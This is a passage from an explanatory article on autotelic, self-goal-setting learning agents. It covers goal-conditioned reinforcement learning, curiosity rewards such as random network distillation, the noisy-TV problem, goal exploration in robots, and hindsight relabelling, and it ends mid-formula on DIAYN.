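# Self-generated goals in open-ended and autotelic learning agents

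## What it means for an agent to set its own goals

Most artificial agents work towards goals that somebody else chose. A chess program plays to win because its designers trained it to, and a warehouse robot fetches whatever crate the order names. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have also built agents that generate their own goals, try to reach them and check whether they have succeeded. These agents are usually called *autotelic*. Much of the vocabulary comes from a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which starts from the observation that children invent problems for themselves and can tell without a teacher when they have solved one. Researchers hoped that a machine that did the same would learn a wide range of skills that no engineer had listed in advance.

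### Reinforcement learning, with one goal and with many

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment. For a simulated robot in a room, it is the position of the robot's arm and of every object. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. Each action leads to a new state and earns a *reward*, a number that a reward function computes from the old state, the action and the new state. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to a stop. Designers often make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from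 now is worth about 0.35.

In the textbook reinforcement learning set-up, a single reward function is part of the environment. The agent receives a reward after each step but has no access to the function that produces it. Someone who wants a ball in a box writes a function that returns 1 when the ball is in the box and 0 otherwise, and the agent learns a policy for that one task. To get the ball onto a shelf instead, they must write another function and train again.

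A *goal-conditioned policy* removes this limit by taking the current goal as an input along with the state. The same network then acts differently in the same room depending on whether the goal is "ball in box" or "ball on shelf". Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Early versions kept a separate policy for each goal, until Schaul and colleagues showed in 2015 that one shared network could transfer skill between goals, including goals it had not been trained on. Goal-conditioning also allows hindsight learning, in which a failed attempt at one goal is used as an example of reaching another. If the robot aims for the box and the ball ends up under the desk, training can relabel the episode as an example of how to get a ball under a desk.

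A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input, but anyone can supply that goal, so having such a policy does not make the goals the agent's own. In standard multi-goal training, engineers define the set of goals beforehand, and the experimenter gives them to the agent one at a time with their reward functions.

### What counts as a goal

In psychology, a goal is a mental representation of something in the future that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. The survey formalizes this as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The encoding $z_g$ is a compact description of the outcome, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence. The *goal-achievement function* $R_g$ tests whether, or how far, the agent has reached that outcome. The agent needs this test in order to learn, and its policy needs the encoding as an input to distinguish one goal from another. All the goals that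 an agent can represent make up its *goal space*.

People make up a wide variety of goals, and some don't fit in a simple goal space. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and a bin, and collected 98 single-player games that people invented for it. They translated each game by hand into a small program that scores a record of what a player did, so each program is a rather elaborate goal-achievement function. Many of the games reused the same parts, and the five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 distinct structures appeared exactly once. One player's game, for example, was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk, which a list of target positions cannot express.

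### Where "autotelic" comes from

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought the word "autotelic", from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end), into the study of motivation in the 1970s. He used it for the difficult activities that absorbed painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others, often with no money or status to gain. He called their absorbed enjoyment flow and attributed it to a match between challenge and skill. A task far above a person's skill causes anxiety, and one far below it causes boredom. Because practice raises skill, the match never lasts, and the person has to find something harder.

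In *The Architecture of Flow*, Luc Steels (2004) tried to turn the idea of flow into a design for machines. He proposed that an agent needs internal sensors for its own skill and for the difficulty of its task, a way to raise or lower that difficulty, and a rule for choosing actions that considers the balance between skill and difficulty as well as usefulness. A vision system could make its task harder by identifying every object in a scene instead of only finding rough contours. His experiments also suggested that such agents must occasionally disturb the levels they have settled on, or they get stuck at a mediocre one.

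By 2020, the meaning of "autotelic" had changed. In their survey, Colas and colleagues apply the word to any architecture in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers supplied the goal encodings, the boundaries of the goal space and the tests for success. More advanced agents learn some of those parts as well. This sense only partly overlaps with Csikszentmihalyi's. His surgeon is absorbed in an operation, but its goal comes from the patient's illness. A program that draws a target at random from a list of ten would meet the survey's definition, though nothing in it resembles flow.

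Whether an agent meets the later definition also depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. The survey gives the example of Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that picks a parameter at the start of each training episode to set how much weight curiosity gets relative to the outside task's score. Its designers never described this as choosing a goal, and they treated the picking as separate from the agent. But if one calls the parameter a goal encoding and draws the boundary to include the picking, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. Whether an agent sets its own goals, at least in this weak sense, is therefore a poor yes-or-no question.

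*A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas, 2023) finds no consensus on how the related term *open-ended* differs from "lifelong" or "autotelic". It reduces the term to one property, which is that the process keeps producing, from time to time and without end, things that an observer considers novel. An autotelic agent can easily lack this property. For example, a program with ten targets will master them all and then have nothing new to do.

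### Prediction and control

When no outside task rewards one goal over another, the agent's motivation to learn has to come from within. *Intrinsic motivation* is a reward that the agent computes internally, for novelty or improvement for example, rather than one it receives from an outside task. But an internal motive can still be extrinsic, as Oudeyer and Kaplan explain in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with the example of a child's homework. A child who works to escape punishment has an external motive. One who works because she dreams of a certain job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the maths for itself is intrinsically motivated. By the same reasoning, a robot that rewards itself for keeping its battery full has an internal motivation that is not intrinsic.

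Their typology separates *knowledge-based* from *competence-based* motivation. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expected with what it observed, and reward things like surprise or better predictions. Competence-based rewards compare a goal the agent set with the outcome it achieved. They also listed a third class, which rewards patterns across the senses at a single moment, such as sight and sound in sync, but most later work uses only the first two. For example, a robot with a knowledge-based reward bounces a ball because the bounces differ from its predictions, without any goal for where the ball should go. A robot with a competence-based reward sets the goal "ball in box", and its reward depends on how its attempts turn out. Knowledge and competence can differ widely, since a robot may predict perfectly that a ball will roll off a sloping table and still be unable to stop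 it.

Curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic in the survey's sense, because autotelic agents need goals and knowledge-based rewards involve none. Oudeyer and Kaplan thought that researchers had barely explored competence-based rewards. Among other measures, they proposed rewarding an agent for getting better at a goal over repeated tries. They offered this as a model of flow, because trivial or hopeless goals allow no improvement and so earn no reward. Twelve years later, the survey covered a whole family of competence-based agents.

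### Language-model agents

A language model turns a prompt into text and keeps nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents acquire capabilities, locates the agent in the loop around the model. In this loop, the model proposes a step, the surrounding software (the harness) carries it out with a tool, such as a program that runs code, and the result goes into the next prompt. The harness also provides memory. In the agent that Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) describe in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, a buffer holds every message of the current run, and a file that the agent can read and write carries notes between runs.

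*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the usual set-up as a policy that picks each action given the history so far and a goal $g$ in ordinary language, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the earlier vocabulary, this is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal encoding is a sentence. A user normally writes that sentence, but Nachkov and colleagues added a step in which the model writes it. If the user gives no task, the agent has instructions to propose one based on its notes. If the user does give a task, the agent may refine, change or replace it.

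### Three layers

All these systems can have aims at three layers. The *designer's objective* is the purpose of the whole system. It is either a reward for competence that an engineer wrote or, in a language-model agent, a *standing instruction*, which is fixed text such as "discover as many diverse things as possible". The *goal-generating procedure* turns that objective into particular goals, using a random draw, a rule that favours some goals over others, or a language model that reads its notes. The *current goal* is the one the agent is pursuing now, along with its encoding and the test for whether it has been achieved.

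A designer wants a simulated robot arm to learn to arrange a ball and an open box in as many ways as it can. She encodes a goal as six numbers, three for the ball's target position and three for the box's, and counts the goal as reached when both objects are within five centimetres of their targets. Her goal-generating procedure logs recent successes in each region of this six-number space and favours regions with high *learning progress*, where the success rate is changing. At the start of an episode, it picks a target that puts the ball inside the box. The arm swings, but the ball hits the rim and rolls to the wall, so the attempt fails. Training relabels the attempt as a way of getting a ball to the wall and updates the policy. The arm has now succeeded in three of its last twenty tries in the original target's region, up from none in the twenty before, so the procedure will probably return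 to that region soon, though it picks a different target for the next episode.

The layers change at very different speeds. The chosen goal changes every episode, the procedure's preferences drift over thousands of episodes, and the designer's objective stays fixed until she edits it. The robot can also choose only some of the things that could happen in the room as goals. It will never pick "box upside down", because the six positions don't include angles, and it could not choose the game with the rug and the desk, because the test depends only on where things end up.

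If a language model controls the arm, the goal space becomes far larger, because any sentence can serve as a goal. "Put the ball in the box, then push the box to the door" needs no new encoding. The designer's objective remains, however. Nachkov and colleagues acknowledge that no system is absolutely open-ended, and that the system prompt constrains an agent's immediate goals even when it is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

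The nearest published scheme comes from robotics. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) separates the *purposes* of designers and users, the robot's internal version of those purposes, called *desires*, and the specific states that satisfy a desire in a given place. "Fruit sorted into different containers" can mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, and apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. The paper's middle level stores a general aim, whereas the middle layer here is a procedure that picks goals, so the two schemes do not match exactly. The paper's scheme does make it easier to notice that the designer's purpose and the robot's version of it can differ. If the designer of the ball-and-box robot wanted a tidy room, her reward for variety will teach it to scatter things, even though every layer below works as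 built.

### Chosen goals and derived subgoals

Suppose the box has a lid and a user asks the robot to put the ball inside. The robot has to open the lid first. "Lid open" is a goal by the definition above, with an encoding and a test, but it is only a subgoal derived from the user's request, even though the user never mentioned it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, grades agents on five levels by how much of this work they take over. Agents at the bottom only execute tasks, those higher up form tasks and break goals into parts, and those at the top interpret what the goal means. A human owns the goal at every level, so even an agent at the top could generate hundreds of subgoals a day without setting any goals of its own.

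It also matters little that no person was involved at the time. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a warehouse robot that detects a critical battery level and goes to a charging station. No user requested the trip, but its purpose is to let the robot continue its main tasks. Similarly, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a child who dislikes cycling but cycles to the court because she loves tennis.

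One way to tell a derived subgoal from a self-generated goal is to take the request away. A robot that was opening a lid only to fulfil the request would no longer have a reason to open it, while a robot that was opening it because its success rate with lids was climbing would carry on. The movement, the goal's encoding, the test for success and the policy can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart often requires looking at what generated the goal as well as watching the robot.

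The distinction blurs when the request is broad. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that different sets of goals can serve the same mission, and ties an agent's autonomy to how rich its set is. On that view, the relevant measure is how much the request leaves open. "Put the ball in the box" nearly determines the subgoal of opening the lid, while "Make the room more interesting" determines very little. A standing instruction to discover diverse things leaves nearly every particular goal to the underlying procedure, though somebody wrote that instruction too. An agent that is allowed to rewrite its user's task, like the one Nachkov and colleagues built, falls somewhere in the middle, and it is hard to see where to draw a sharp line.

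We can take the layers one at a time and ask how engineers build each one and what narrows the choice it makes.

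## Rewarding curiosity: novelty, surprise and prediction error

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player steers an explorer through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that presses buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps, and leaves that room once every few million. Until the agent finds a reward, its score stays at zero, so a reinforcement learning algorithm has no reward signal to learn from.

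The common remedy is a bonus that the agent computes for itself, so that it can learn something in the meantime. Its total reward at step $t$ becomes

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}$$

where $r_t^{e}$ comes from the game, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much the intrinsic part counts. The learning algorithm can stay the same, because it maximizes a sum of numbers regardless of their origin. The bonuses in this section are all knowledge-based, so none of them needs a goal.

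### Counting visits

The simplest bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the agent receives 0.05 on the first visit, 0.025 on the fourth and 0.005 on the hundredth. The formula uses a square root because the margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The bonus therefore falls at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about where its actions lead.

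Counting works on a small grid. In a video game, a screen that differs by one pixel is a different state, and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, got round this with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which estimates how probable a screen is given the screens so far. Call its estimate $\rho$ before one more sighting of the screen and $\rho'$ after it. If the model were a plain tally of $N$ sightings among $n$ screens, then $\rho = N/n$ and $\rho' = (N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving the two equations gives a count from the probabilities alone:

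$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose one more sighting of a screen raises its estimated probability from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is $0.02 \times 0.97 / 0.01$, or about 2, so the screen is still nearly new. If the estimate only rises to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. Similar screens get similar probabilities, so a well-known room still counts as familiar when a skull in it has moved a few pixels.

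Bellemare and colleagues tested the bonus on Atari games that are hard to explore by pressing buttons at random. On Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents at the time scored close to zero, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 rooms consistently, and one run reached 6,600 points.

### Predicting what happens next

In another approach, the agent trains a *forward model* to predict the next state from the current state and action, and its reward is the size of the model's error. Predicting every pixel would be a poor choice. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of each leaf, so an agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it.

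Their *intrinsic curiosity module* therefore predicts a compressed description of the screen, written $\phi(s)$. To learn this description, an *inverse model* looks at $\phi$ for two consecutive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. This training gives the description a reason to keep whatever the action changed, and no reason to keep the leaves. The forward model then uses the current description and the action to predict the next description, and the bonus is

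$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. The real module used 288 features, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. A robot pushes a ball for the first time, and the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.5) when the result is (0.6, 0.2). The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.09, so with $\eta = 1$ the bonus is 0.125. After many pushes, the model predicts (0.58, 0.21) and the bonus is 0.00025. The push has stopped paying, and the agent will do better elsewhere.

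Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a maze of nine rooms built on the game Doom, where the only reward was 1 point for finding a vest within 2,100 steps. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest, an agent with the same learning algorithm but no curiosity never found it, while the curious agent learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs. They also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying confined it to a part of the game it already knew. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through, because the jump takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

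Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, repeated the no-reward experiment in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the end of each episode from the agent, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent rewarded for every moment it stays alive will learn to play well. Even without that signal, agents using features from an inverse model outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. Burda and colleagues suggest this is partly because designers lay out games so that a curious player keeps moving forward. In games where novelty and points were not aligned, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play.

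### Random network distillation

A few months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the future from the prediction problem. They created a *target network* $f$ with random weights and never trained it. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, learns to reproduce the target's output on each screen $x$ that the agent sees, and the bonus is the predictor's error:

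$$r_t^{i} = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor's error in matching it is useful because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen. If the target gives (0.9, −0.3) for a new room and the predictor gives (0.4, 0.1), the bonus is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41. Once the room is familiar and the predictor gives (0.88, −0.29), the bonus falls to 0.0005.

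Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with a forward-prediction bonus and with the same learning algorithm alone. Each run used 128 copies of the game and nearly two billion frames. These were the mean scores at the end of training on four of their six games:

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
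| Forward-prediction bonus | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the best agent trained with the bonus often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run finished the first level. An agent with no access to the score found 21 rooms in its best run. The bonus did not help on Pitfall!, where no method scored any points.

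Later agents scored much higher. Go-Explore, a 2019 method that stores the places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further, averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2020 Agent57, the algorithm from the previous section that adjusts how much weight it gives to curiosity, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari set.

### The noisy TV problem

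A well-known flaw of rewarding prediction error is that random noise can keep producing reward indefinitely. For example, an agent's maze might contain a television showing static, next to a door that leads to a new room. If the screen is a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. The error for the room might also start at 0.25, but it would shrink as the forward model learned what the room looks like.

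| Visits | Error at the door | Error at the TV | Door: improvement since last row | TV: improvement since last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | | |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |

At first, the door and the television give the same reward. By the hundredth visit, the television gives 25 times as much, so a policy that maximizes reward will keep the agent in front of it. The learning algorithm is working correctly, but the agent receives only the sum of two kinds of uncertainty: *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from too little experience and can be removed with more, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience the agent gathers.

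This also happened without a television in the experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. The agent with the forward-prediction bonus went back and forth between two rooms, which explains its score of 400.

The intrinsic curiosity module can ignore noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, which is the simplest version of the problem. When Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, it still got a perfect score on the 270-step vest task. But if the agent has a remote control and each press brings up a random picture, the picture depends on the agent's action, so keeping information about it can help the inverse model infer that action. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric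 Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that Burda's group showed this weakness by giving a curious agent such a remote.

Random network distillation avoids part of the difficulty, since the target network always gives the same output for the same screen. But random pictures are still new, so they can keep producing a bonus. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) compares the current view with a memory of earlier ones and gives a bonus only if the agent would need many steps to reach the current view from those. Changing the channel on a television produces no bonus because each picture is one button press away from the last. Mavor-Parker and colleagues instead trained the forward model to estimate how noisy each outcome is, as a variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and subtracted that estimate from the error. For the pixel above, subtracting a variance of 0.25 from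 the error of 0.25 leaves a bonus of zero.

Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described the problem and a solution in the early 1990s. His first curious system, in 1990, rewarded prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a large error would soon shrink. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), he pointed out that such a system will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding improvement in prediction instead, as in the two right-hand columns of the table. The agent then gets no reward from the television, even at the start, and gets reward from the door only until it knows the room. Rewarding improvement also keeps the agent from fixating on things that are predictable in principle but too complicated for its model, which a noise estimate may not detect.

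His system had a second module that learned how reliable the forward model's predictions were in each situation, and the reward was the change in that reliability after each training step. He tested it in a small world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random, because the curious agent soon stopped spending time on the random ones. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005), a short history of the idea, calls the two rules Curiosity Principle 1 and Curiosity Principle 2.

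Improvement is harder to measure than error because it requires comparing the model before and after learning. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do this, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods required too much computation to scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the error that the previous version of the forward model would have made, then subtracting the current model's error from that prediction.

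Hou and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a simple driving task, with an extra action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. The noise cut the share of states their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%. Six rival methods lost between 33% and 86% of their coverage, including random network distillation, which fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. But without the noise, four of the six rivals explored more than their agent did, so rewarding improvement has a drawback in a predictable world. On Montezuma's Revenge, they report that their agent needed 20 million steps to reach a meaningful score, against 50 million for random network distillation.

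### Curiosity in language models

Rewards are similarly sparse when a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that only the final answer earns a reward, not the reasoning steps before it. Such models also tend to settle too early on one way of solving problems.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried counting. They converted each response into a vector and sorted the vectors into cells, so that they could reward the model for landing in rarely used ones. Most responses fell into the same few neighbouring cells, and the counts could hardly distinguish one line of reasoning from another. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written. For a response of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is

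$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $o_t$, given the question $q$ and the text so far. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

Without a cap, this bonus would reward improbable nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limited it to a fraction of the ordinary reward. If the cap is a quarter, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise only to −0.75. Unusual correct answers therefore receive the highest rewards and confident wrong answers the lowest. For learning algorithms that also train a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward, they added a bonus for situations where several copies of the critic's output layer disagree. Together, the two bonuses improved results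 by about 3 points over standard training on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a similar reward for improbable steps of reasoning, with a penalty that stops a few very rare tokens from dominating it. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses uncertainty as a trigger instead of a reward. When an agent that operates a phone is unsure how an app works, it looks up information and writes itself a card of notes. In all three cases somebody else supplies the problem, and curiosity only affects how the model solves it.

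### What a curiosity reward leaves out

The curious Mario agent's policy maps the screen to button presses without representing an aim such as "reach the end of the level". The curiosity reward supplies neither the encoding nor the test that a goal needs, because it only measures how unfamiliar the last moment was. For the same reason, a person can't ask an agent like this to put a ball in a box. The agent would be rewarded for that outcome only while it could not yet predict it.

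Observers can easily mistake the effects of a novelty bonus for a goal. Once the agent with random network distillation had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and still earn a bonus.

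The curiosity reward also fades for whatever the agent has learned. In the runs trained without the score, the agent picked up keys and opened doors because they led to new rooms, but it had no reason to repeat this once it became routine, and its scores fell back. The fading reward can also damage the skill itself. Pathak and colleagues took their Mario agent from the first level to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After they trained it there on curiosity alone, the distance fell to 97. The agent could not get past a difficult spot and everything before it was familiar, so it had almost no reward left and its policy slowly deteriorated, which they compare to boredom.

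Designers can still steer a curious agent by choosing what counts as surprising. Features from an inverse model capture what the agent's own actions affect, so it gets no reward for watching leaves blow in the wind. A bonus for reaching states far from those it has already seen removes the reward for watching random images on a television. Curiosity can also prepare an agent for a later goal. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity in one maze, then rewarded it for finding a vest in another. It learned the second task faster than an agent that started from scratch.

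An exploration bonus is less effective when a plan requires giving up immediate reward. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge ends behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. To finish, the agent must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so their agent only rarely found the solution. The plan is easy to state as a goal, "stand at the last two doors with two keys", and an agent able to represent that goal could practise it directly.

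## How a goal is represented and where the set of possible goals comes from

An agent that sets its own goals needs a way to represent a goal and a procedure for practising it. Roboticists had such a procedure, called an *intrinsically motivated goal exploration process*, before deep reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) describes a general version and several working robots, some of which need no neural network.

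### The goal exploration loop

In the simplest version, the robot keeps a memory of every movement it has tried. Each entry holds the settings of the movement, the situation at the start and the outcome. The robot then repeats six steps:

1. Choose a goal, such as a target position for a joystick.
2. Find the stored movement whose starting situation and outcome come closest to the current situation and the goal.
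3. Make small random changes to that movement's settings.
4. Carry out the new movement.
5. Record what happened to every object, including those the goal did not mention.
6. Score the result against the goal, and update the estimates that guide the next choice of goal.

Suppose the goal is to push a joystick to (0.8, 0.6), and the robot's memory holds one movement that pushed it to (0.2, 0.1) and another that pushed it to (0.7, 0.4). The second result is closer to the goal, at a distance of 0.22 compared with 0.78, so the robot tries a variation of that movement. This pushes the joystick to (0.75, 0.7), which is 0.11 from the goal. The robot stores the new movement in memory and can use it as a starting point for other goals nearby. Meanwhile, a slower process can use the same memory to train a more precise policy.

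The random changes in step 3 cause trouble when the robot needs a tool. If the whole movement varies, the arm usually misses the stick it grabbed last time. Forestier and colleagues therefore kept the stored movement unchanged up to the point where the target object started to move, and varied only the rest. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pick up a stick to reach a toy. By the end of training, the arm moved the toy in 53% of the attempts that aimed at it, compared with 0.9% when the whole movement varied.

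### A robot with two joysticks

One experiment used a real humanoid robot whose left arm could reach two joysticks. The right joystick steered a small toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball turned on a light when it moved fast and made a sound when it hit the edge. The humanoid tracked 15 objects, counting its own hand, the light and the sound. It could not control eight of them, including two other toy robots that moved at random. The record of each movement had 310 dimensions.

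Each object had its own goal space, so the robot first picked an object and then a target for it. Forestier and colleagues compared several ways of picking, and measured the share of each object's possible positions that the robot reached. These are the medians, in percent:

| How the robot set its goals | Left joystick | Right joystick | Ball | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goals, random movements | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
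| Always a goal for the ball | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| One goal covering all objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A random object each time | 18 | 11 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Objects with high learning progress | 22 | 18 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| A sequence written by the researchers | 26 | 17 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The robot that always aimed at the ball almost never moved it. Until a movement touches the ball, every movement in its memory leaves the ball in the same place, so none is a better starting point than another. The robots that practised with several objects, one at a time, reached the ball through intermediate objects. Random movements hit the left joystick about 2.9% of the time. Practising with the left joystick moved the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and practising with the right one moved the toy robot in 23%.

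The third row shows how much the form of the goal can matter. A single goal covering all the objects can require one to move left while another moves right, and it includes targets for objects the robot cannot affect. The robot given such goals explored nothing beyond its own hand. It also lacked the improved method of varying movements, so the encoding may not explain the whole difference. The separate goal spaces came from the researchers, who supplied the list of objects and the sensors that tracked them.

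The researchers described each goal by an object's position at five moments during the movement. The joysticks spring back when the robot lets go, so a goal that gave only the final position could not express "push the joystick to the left".

### Positions, pictures, codes, sentences and programs

The same idea, a ball in a box, looks different in each of the main encodings:

| Encoding | "Ball in box" becomes | Test for success | What limits the goal space |
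|---|---|---|---|
| Target position | Coordinates for the ball and the box | Distance below a threshold | The variables that an engineer chose |
| Image | A picture of the ball in the box | Similarity to the camera's view | The pictures the agent has learned from |
| Learned skill code | "Skill 3", if that skill happens to do it | A second network recognizes the skill | The number of codes and what the second network can see |
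| Sentence | "Put the ball in the box" | A classifier compares the sentence with the scene | The words and patterns the agent knows |
| Program | A function that returns 1 if the ball is inside | Running the function | The programming language and the data it can read |

When goals are images, engineers don't have to choose variables to describe them. According to the survey by Colas and colleagues, the agent usually trains a generative model on the images it has seen, then takes goals from that model or from real images. It succeeds when compressed versions of the goal and the current view are close enough. Because the model generates images like those it learned from, it rarely produces unfamiliar goals. An image also specifies too much. An agent in a room with three red cats can't match a picture of a dog and a lion, and no single picture can mean "any plant, as long as it has grown".

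### Learning from the wrong outcome

With any of these encodings, an untrained agent fails nearly every time and gets almost no reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with *hindsight relabelling*, the technique from the first section that let an agent use a missed box as practice for a different goal. The algorithm stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal the attempt reached.

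In one example, an agent must make a row of bits match a target row by flipping one bit per step. The reward is 0 for a step that produces the target and −1 for any other step. Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1011. If the agent flips the second, third and fourth bits in turn, it produces 0100, 0110 and 0111. The reward is −1 each time, which gives the agent no hint about what to do differently.

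The algorithm then copies the attempt and changes the goal to 0111, the row that the agent ended with. The rewards become −1, −1 and 0. From the last step, the agent learns to flip the fourth bit when only that bit differs from the goal, whatever the goal is. Relabelling raised the longest row that the algorithm could solve from 13 bits to at least 50. It solved 50-bit rows easily, though they have about a quadrillion possible states.

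Relabeling a failed attempt with a goal it did reach works because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the world's response to them. The agent must be able to check whether any attempt met any goal and to find a goal that a given state satisfies, and its learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions taken in pursuit of a different goal. Finding a goal is easy when goals are target positions, because the agent only has to read off where the object is. Andrychowicz and colleagues used such goals to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box into the air, with only success or failure as feedback. The resulting policies also worked on a physical arm without further training.

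### Skills that get their meaning during training

*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) represents goals as codes whose meanings are learned during training. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a code $z$ at random from a fixed list and gives it to the policy as an input for the whole episode. A second network, the *discriminator*, guesses the code from the states the agent visits. The agent earns reward when the code is easy to guess, so different codes come to produce different behaviour.

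The method maximizes

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

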